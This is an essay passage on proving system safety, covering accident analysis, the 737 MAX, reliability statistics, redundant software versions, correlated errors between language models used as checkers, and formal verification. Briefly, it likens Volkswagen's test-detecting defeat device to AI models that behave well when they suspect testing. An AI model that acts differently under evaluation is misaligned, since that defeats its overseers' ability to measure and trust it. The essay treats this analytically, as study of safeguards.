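The record looks slightly better than it was because the ships did not document errors that someone corrected in time. Experienced crew estimated that the fleet had six or seven serious wrong settings in 20 years. Leveson and colleagues add that the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they can't be sure which habits produced the safety. The researchers also watched carriers in peacetime, when a crew could delay flights without much consequence. Stopping a landing over open sea is almost always safe, but at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come close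 to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. People also need time to catch a failure, and Flight 72's computers pitched the aircraft down before the crew could do anything.

### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, thinks Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both wrongly assumed that accidents begin when a part fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 even though, according to investigators, every part did what its specification required. Sensors in the landing legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, as expected. The software's designers had understood the signal to mean that the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines during the descent.

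In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson classes this loss and Ariane 5's as errors in the design of the whole system. The Communications of the ACM column, whose writers say they created a method for finding such errors, argues that many, perhaps most, software-related accidents come from flawed requirements. On this view, much of what companies call unforeseeable is something nobody asked about systematically.

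The method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Its steps are easiest to follow with the lander as an example.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is the destruction of the spacecraft. The hazard is that it reaches the ground too fast.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. The software commands the engines, and the leg sensors tell it about touchdown.
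3. **Find the unsafe commands.** For each command, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. "Shut down the engines" is dangerous if the craft is still in the air.
4. **Work out what could cause them.** The software might shut down the engines if it wrongly registered a landing. The analysts then ask what could produce a false touchdown signal, including normal events such as the legs unfolding.

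Older methods usually start from the components. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could break and what would follow. FMEA could easily miss the lander's problem, because no component broke. But STPA can easily look good when applied to an accident whose cause is already known. Its third step replaces trillions of combinations with a few questions about each command, but its fourth step still relies on someone knowing, or finding out, that unfolding legs jolt the sensors.

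Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis in a 2015 experiment in which 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements than the other methods, but beginners needed more time for it. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use. Specialists may work differently from students, and when Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared analyses of one car's collision-avoidance system in 2019, FMEA and STPA gave similar results. STPA probably does help with errors of interaction, but there is too little evidence to say how much.

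### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people.

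Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar fault in the tail controls and respond within four seconds. It therefore rated such a failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

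People at Boeing had questioned both the assumption and the sensor, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept the four-second assumption. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. The following year, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and the FAA agreed that pilots' manuals did not have to mention MCAS.

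Boeing would have seen the alarms the pilots faced if it had simulated the single sensor failure that caused them. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulations moved the tail without including the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in service. A false reading also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to diagnose the problem amid several alarms. Boeing's best defence is that nobody had tested this combination, which seems to have been missing from its list.

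The repair required no new knowledge either. Boeing had already considered the failure of one sensor and discounted it. MCAS now compares the two sensors, does nothing if they disagree too much, and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high.

### Unforeseen or ignored?

Hindsight makes this kind of judgement too easy because, as Cook points out, warnings look much clearer once people know how events ended than they did at the time. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), Perrow describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that US safety inspectors approved shortly after the Bhopal disaster. Nine months later, a leak there put about 135 people in hospital. The inspectors returned and found "an accident waiting to happen". Perrow attributes the earlier approval to incompetence, but hindsight may also have made the dangers easier to see on the second visit.

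Documents written before an accident are better evidence, although investigators still choose which ones to quote. A large aircraft project produces many worried emails, and most of the worries come to nothing, so it helps to ask how specific a warning was and how much acting on it would have cost. The question about MCAS was specifically about the sensor that later failed, and the aircraft already carried a second one. Inspecting every glued joint on the early 737s would have cost far more, which makes the FAA's 1987 decision easier to understand, although the FAA knew about the danger when it decided.

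Often the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. Judge and colleagues call these cases "unknown knowns", and Boeing's findings about Aloha's aircraft fit the description. The operator of the Fukushima plant, where a tsunami led to meltdowns in 2011, later admitted that it had ignored warnings about tsunamis. Japan's parliamentary inquiry concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

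A failure can also change category as people learn about it. When Boeing designed the first 737s in the 1960s, its engineers had little reason to expect that small cracks would join so suddenly. By 1987, they and the FAA knew that the joints were cracking. With the MAX, the change took weeks. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash came about three months after the estimate.

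## Can testing or duplicated systems show that a dangerous failure is rare enough?

Developers who can't list every dangerous situation can still try to show that dangerous failures are rare. They can run the system for a long time and count its failures, or build several versions and rely on them not to fail together. Both methods work for moderate reliability targets, but the most dangerous systems need failure rates far lower than either method can demonstrate.

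### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a system passes *n* tests without failing, and the tests resemble real use. If it has probability *p* of failing each test, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula that also gives the chance of missing a hidden flaw. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the tester can rule out every value of *p* that would have given it less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value left satisfies

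(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The tester can then state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below

3/*n*

A million clean tests therefore support an upper limit of three failures in a million. For a system that runs continuously, *n* can stand for hours or miles. The 95 percent means that the method sets the limit too low at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the chance that this particular system is safe enough, which also depends on what people knew before the tests.

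Airliners have a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not as strict as it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets the target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The Airbus filter that failed on Flight 72 had a record of 28 million flight hours. Even if it had never failed, that record would have supported a limit of only one failure in about 9 million hours.

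Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, but the systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

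### Fixing faults along the way

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so the program should improve as they go. Reliability growth models use statistics on past failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied these models to data from an earlier experiment. After the first fix, one program still failed on 98 percent of its inputs, and after the sixth it failed on fewer than one in a thousand. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's six programs, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

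Testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

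A fix can also add a new fault, as happened when Airbus redesigned its filter. In most reliability growth models, fixes always work or the effect of an occasional bad one is averaged out. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for safety-critical software because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. A cautious tester would have to restart much of the count after every change.

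### What earlier evidence adds

Nobody tests an airliner's software with no idea of whether it is any good. Littlewood and Strigini therefore used Bayesian statistics, which combines what people believed before a test with what the test showed. For someone who starts with no opinion at all, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours without failing, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, is

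*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. It would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

Earlier evidence can improve these odds. In a simple version of the model, it counts as *b* extra hours of running without failure, so *b* + *t*₀ replaces *t*₀ in the formula. If the earlier evidence counts as a million hours, the system starts with an even chance of running another million hours without failure. Testing it for 1,000 hours without failure raises that figure only to 1,001,000. Almost all of the confidence therefore comes from the earlier evidence and depends on how sound that evidence is.

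A developer's track record is one possible reason for confidence in a new system. If all of a company's *n* earlier projects met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the company knows all ten systems met the target and that the new project is much like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

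Engineers in other fields can often test a part under more stress than it will face in use. A beam that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected load. Software usually has no equivalent test, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when a single stress gets too high.

Regulators have mostly accepted these limits. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that sets out good development practice rather than a numerical target for software errors, because no available method could show that a program had met such a target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level. Yet the standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

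The software may still be safe. Airliners carry a lot of software and fly tens of millions of hours a year, yet software has caused few of their crashes, so good practice seems to produce very reliable programs. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can know a new program is that reliable until it has been in service for a very long time.

Designers can sometimes avoid needing such a high figure. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants in 1991 told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it had to act. Thirty thousand tests without a failure can support that figure, and plants get the rest of their protection from separate equipment. Emergency systems are also easier to test because they seldom have to act. According to Butler and Finelli, if a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts once a day could reach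 the aviation target in about 1.3 years of testing. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing.

### Driverless cars

The safety target for a driverless car is much less demanding than the target for an airliner because people crash cars relatively often. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

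That is the minimum, because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. If the cars were really 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer at all, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, drove 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the technology. RAND added in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that accurate figures might not be available until very many of the cars were on the road.

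Waymo reports that its cars have since driven almost exactly that distance without a human driver, reaching 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. They accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, which supports Kalra and Paddock's argument that the proof would come after release.

The mileage still doesn't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Whether to count that death is debatable, since the robotaxi did nothing wrong but the human death rate includes people killed by someone else's mistake. If it counts, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

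Less severe crashes are more common, so the same mileage reveals much more about them. Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers in the same areas, in crashes per million miles:

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

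These figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. After three such crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 7.8/*n*, or 0.03 per million miles. That is roughly a seventh of the human rate, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

The comparison could still be unfair, because Waymo reports even minor scrapes while people leave many crashes unreported. Without a correction, this makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes, but it uses a national estimate that may not fit every city, and too large a correction would make its cars look too safe by comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison using crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In *Waymo’s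 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. For injury crashes, the rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

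### When the tests don't match real use

All of these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini making this point about Kalra and Paddock's argument, which he otherwise considers correct. A car's record supports predictions only about the kind of driving it has already done.

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, so its 271 million miles are no evidence about how Waymo's cars handle closed freeway lanes, which they repeatedly drove into in the autumn of 2026. *Rise of the machines*, a paper by IIHS researchers, similarly limits its conclusions to the vehicles studied.

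Waymo also keeps changing its software and expanding to new places, and a strict tester would restart the count after each change. Waymo replies that its results held up after it added airports and expanded in Atlanta, where it had 86 percent fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles. This is good evidence that such changes have not made the cars much more dangerous, but weaker evidence about the next change, since a single update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had. CrowdStrike's first few releases of its new rule type also worked, before a later one crashed customers' computers.

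A manufacturer can also deliberately make a test give the wrong result. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. During the test, a car sits on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software monitored the steering, speed, running time and air pressure, and ran the emissions controls fully when these matched a test. On the road, it weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

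In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and carried out a recall that made little difference. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models, it admitted installing the software, known as a defeat device. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

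More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars behaved well in every one. An ordinary backdoor escapes testing because testers are unlikely to hit on its trigger, whereas Volkswagen's software used the test itself as a trigger for good behaviour. A tester can respond by making the test indistinguishable from normal use, or by taking measurements during normal use, as the West Virginia researchers did. (AI models that suspect they are being tested pose a similar problem, which a later section takes up.)

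### Why separate versions fail together

If testers can't show that one program fails less than once in a billion hours, several less reliable programs might together achieve that failure rate. In a method called N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once.

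Duplication could make system failures much rarer. Butler and Finelli's example has three versions that each fail once in a million runs, a rate that testers can check in a few million clean runs. If the failures are independent, any given pair fails together once in a trillion runs. A joint failure of any of the three pairs makes the system fail, so it fails about three times in a trillion runs, or roughly once in 100 million hours at one run per second. Without independence, the same three versions could fail together as often as about once in 100 hours, or never.

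Engineers can reasonably assume that parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies wear out independently. Separate teams of programmers, however, have similar training and read the same specification. They may also find the same parts of a problem hard, which is enough to make their programs fail together even if the teams never communicate.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this mathematically in 1985. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Two teams working separately will both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs the system will meet, the probability that both versions fail is

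E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. If failures were independent, the figure would be only (E[θ])². Since a variance can't be negative, the true figure is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. A single version then fails on 1 percent × 10 percent of inputs, or one in 1,000. When the first version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second has a 10 percent chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times the rate of one in a million that independence would imply.

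Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard with one method might be easy with another. If the two methods' weak points overlap less than chance would suggest, the versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But designers would have to know in advance which methods differ in that way, and usually they don't.

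### Twenty-seven versions

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, separately wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate program they trusted.

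The versions were fairly reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on about 0.07 percent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused more than one version to fail. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Some of the programmers had mishandled the same special cases in the geometry, such as three points in a straight line.

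Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several colleagues disputed the result. They argued that the students had not followed the method's strict rules for development and testing, and that more carefully developed versions would have shared fewer faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had never claimed that the method was useless.

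The critics were probably right that better development would have removed many of the shared faults, but that wouldn't make the versions fail independently. The faults that remain may well be in the hardest parts of the problem, where Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that versions will fail together. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed Knight and Leveson's conclusion.

They also explain why no experiment can justify assuming that versions of the most reliable systems fail independently. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, a pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run it for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. That result would look like evidence of independence, even though joint failures were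 about 1,000 times as frequent as independence would predict. Experiments on less reliable programs produce enough joint failures to study, but nobody knows whether the results apply to more reliable ones.

The joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed several hundred times less often than a single version. A 19-fold improvement may be worth paying for, but a developer who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the benefit of voting.

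### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

AI developers face the same problem when they use one language model to check another's work. The check is worth little if both models make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four choices, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

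Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tended to make more of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed, so a developer who chooses a checker from a different company may not avoid shared mistakes.

This could have a fairly innocent explanation. Good models answer the easy questions correctly, so the ones they get wrong are difficult or misleading, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Some test questions also have an incorrect official answer, so two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Models trained on much of the same text may also share false beliefs. A developer who wants to rely on a checker needs to measure how often it misses the other model's actual errors, because a checker can have excellent overall accuracy and still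 miss most of them. The models in the study are older than those in use at the end of 2026, so the 60 percent figure may no longer hold.

### What extra layers still achieve

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. It can help even if the safeguards do not fail independently. In the example with hard inputs, adding a second version cut failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a tenfold reduction. If the two versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been a thousandfold.

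When safeguards' failures are correlated, the benefit of adding more soon shrinks. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous situation in 100. If they fail independently, one situation in a million gets past all three. Now suppose that one situation in 1,000 defeats all three for the same reason, and their other failures are independent. About 1.08 situations in 1,000 get past the first two safeguards, and the third reduces this only to about 1.00. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would add almost nothing, but one without that weakness could stop most of the remaining situations.

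Designers therefore gain more from adding a safeguard that works differently than from duplicating an existing one, as Ariane 5's designers did with its guidance unit. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, stopped dragging the pedestrian because it detected wheel slip, which it could do without recognising a person.

Correlated failures are a bigger problem when someone is attacking the system, because the attacker can look for the one situation in 1,000 that defeats every layer. Extra layers can still make the search slower and more expensive, especially if the attacker can't tell which layer stopped an attempt. They can also raise an alarm while the attacker is still searching.

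Designers can sometimes justify multiplying two probabilities. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby considered a complex main system backed up by a safeguard simple enough that it might contain no faults. They multiplied the chance that the main system fails on a given occasion by the chance that the safeguard contains any fault. Whether the safeguard has a fault doesn't depend on what the main system does on that occasion, so this avoids assuming that the two fail on different inputs.

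If the main system fails once in 10,000 occasions and there is a 1 percent chance that the safeguard is faulty, both will fail together at most once in a million occasions. But the 1 percent is a judgement about the safeguard's design, and experts who are too optimistic about one system may be too optimistic about the other. Tests without failures also can't show on their own that the safeguard has no faults, because they only put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail.

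## Can a mathematical proof guarantee that a safeguard works?

A mathematical proof, unlike a run of tests, can cover every input, including those nobody thought of. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical specification of what a program should do, then prove that the program, or a model of it, meets the specification. A computer checks each step of the proof. This has worked very well on small, carefully designed programs. But every proof relies on assumptions about the world outside the program, and on a specification that could be wrong.

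### What no program can decide

No universal checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever do something forbidden, such as opening a safe without the right code. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

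The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if it is "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, H's prediction is wrong either way.

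Rice's theorem follows in three steps, using the safe as an example:

1. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever opens the safe without the right code.
2. Take any program M and input *x*. Write a new program that runs M on *x*, ignores the result, and then opens the safe.
3. The new program opens the safe only if M stops on *x*. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

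For any other property, the new program ends by imitating a program that has it. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) The new program also resembles a backdoor, with M as the trigger and opening the safe as the payload. Therefore, no tool can find every backdoor in every program without raising false alarms. The next section covers separate limits that researchers have proved for trained AI models.

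Software can still be verified. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a developer only has to prove something about one program and can keep that program simple enough for the proof to be feasible. A reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about people who cite the halting problem as an objection to verification.

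A checker can also approve only programs it can prove safe and reject all others. It will reject some harmless programs, which programmers will have to rewrite. Rust, one of the safer programming languages that reduced memory errors in Android, works this way. Checking every possible state of a real computer is also possible in principle because its memory is limited, but it is impractical because even one kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states.

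### The seL4 kernel

The best-known formally verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps other programs from interfering with each other. In 2009, its developers finished proving that about 8,700 lines of C code did what the specification required. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the kernel took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

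According to the seL4 project's website, the proofs rule out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common programming errors in the kernel. The proved code could not contain an error like the miscalculated length in EDK II, even one that only an unusual message would trigger.

The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. The developers later removed the compiler from this list. An automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code, at least at moderate levels of optimisation, so seL4's users no longer have to trust the compiler. If Thompson's altered compiler added a backdoor to the kernel, this check should fail. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists some of the remaining assumptions:

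- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct.
- Nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it works as the mathematical model predicts.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold recently used data and memory addresses.

People review these parts by hand. The developers say they made the assumptions because their project had limited resources, and that others could in theory eliminate them. Researchers have since proved a theorem about xv6, a small teaching kernel, that covers its boot code and assembly code, though the theorem still relies on a mathematical model of the processor.

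The main uncertainty about a proved safeguard is whether the proof's assumptions are true. If there are five assumptions, each with a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 percent, whether or not they are independent. By Littlewood and Rushby's argument, a main system that fails once in 10,000 occasions would fail together with this safeguard at most once in 200,000. That is useful, but a 5 percent chance of a false assumption is far too high to support a claim that the safeguard alone would fail less than once in a billion hours.

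### The CompCert compiler

Another proved program is the C compiler CompCert. Its proof shows that the assembly code it produces behaves like the original C program. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study that tested CompCert and other C compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

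Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point. In CompCert, they found errors in the part that reads the C program, which had no proof then, and a model of one type of processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. But in the optimising part, which CompCert's proof covered, they found none of the errors that other compilers made. By early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing, they could no longer make the newest version of CompCert produce wrong code.

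The study is good evidence for the value of proof because Yang and colleagues tested all the compilers in the same way and had a strong incentive to find a bug in the proved part. They also found that the remaining errors were just outside the part covered by the proof.

### Where proved systems have failed

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three distributed systems, which store data across several servers and had been proved correct. They found 16, none of them in the proved parts of the code. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected those parts to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, the proof assumed that no message would arrive twice, but the system used a type of network connection that can deliver duplicates, which could leave the servers with inconsistent data.

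An attack on Wi-Fi called KRACK, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the same year, exploited something that a proof had left out entirely. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this exchange, or handshake, kept the key secret and that nobody could forge its messages. The attack works as follows:

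1. The router sends the third message. The phone installs the key, which means it starts encrypting with it, and replies with the fourth message.
2. For each packet of data, the phone uses the key and a counter to calculate a stream of bits, then combines the stream with the data. The counter goes up with every packet, so each stream should be new.
3. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The router reacts as though the third message had been lost and sends it again, as the Wi-Fi standard allows.
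4. The phone installs the same key again and resets the counter. Its next packets use the same streams as earlier ones.

If *K* is a repeated stream, *A* and *B* are two packets, and ⊕ is the operation that combines them bit by bit, then

(*A* ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*B* ⊕ *K*) = *A* ⊕ *B*

The stream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess what *A* contained, such as a standard web request, can work out *B* without learning the key. The attack was much worse on some Android and Linux devices. Their software erased the key from memory after installing it, normally a sensible precaution, so the second time it installed a key made entirely of zeros.

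The 2005 proof was still correct. The key stayed secret and nobody forged a message. But the mathematical model ended when the phone and router agreed on a key, before the phone installed it, so nobody could use the model to check whether the phone might install the same key twice. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a new proof that included installation and showed that the repaired version resisted these attacks.

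Spectre, a group of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, broke an assumption about hardware. To save time, a modern processor often predicts the result of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the work. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading from it. An attacker supplies many valid positions, so that the processor predicts the next one will also be valid, then supplies one beyond the end. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte from outside the list and uses it to choose which part of memory to load next. It then discards both results, but that part of memory stays in the cache, where reading it takes less time. The attacker times reads from several parts of memory and infers the secret byte from which one is fastest.

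A proof that the program never reads past the end of the list can remain true during the attack, because the processor discards the result of the forbidden read. The proof still fails to protect the secret, because its model of the processor leaves out the processor's guesses and the timing of its operations. Some engineers have added both to their models, but the next attack could still use something else the models omit.

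### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed using proofs to make AI systems safe. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls for three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
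- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

Suppose an AI schedules power stations. The world model would contain the equations for how electricity flows and a range of possible demand. The specification might forbid loading any power line beyond its limit. Before each new schedule takes effect, the verifier would have to prove that the schedule keeps every line within its limit for any demand in the range. If the verifier finds no proof, the old schedule stays in place.

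This is probably the best case for the proposal. Engineers understand the physics, and a line's load is easy to measure. The verifier can check each schedule without anyone having to understand the AI that wrote it. Even if the AI had a backdoor, a dangerous schedule would not pass, as long as the AI could affect the grid only through schedules.

Researchers have also proved properties of small trained AI models. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did so for experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A specification could therefore define a dangerous situation as a range of distances and speeds. A driverless car's camera supplies millions of numbers, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images with a pedestrian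 in them. The Cruise car's developers could have written "do not move with a person underneath" as a specification, but they would have had no mathematical definition of what the sensors show when a person is there.

Critics say most of the world is like the camera image. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. The reply beneath it says physicists do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws behind everyday life. This may be true, but it doesn't help much, because nobody can calculate from those laws whether a drug will harm a patient or a message will mislead a voter. Specifying such harms is even harder, because people disagree about what counts as misleading.

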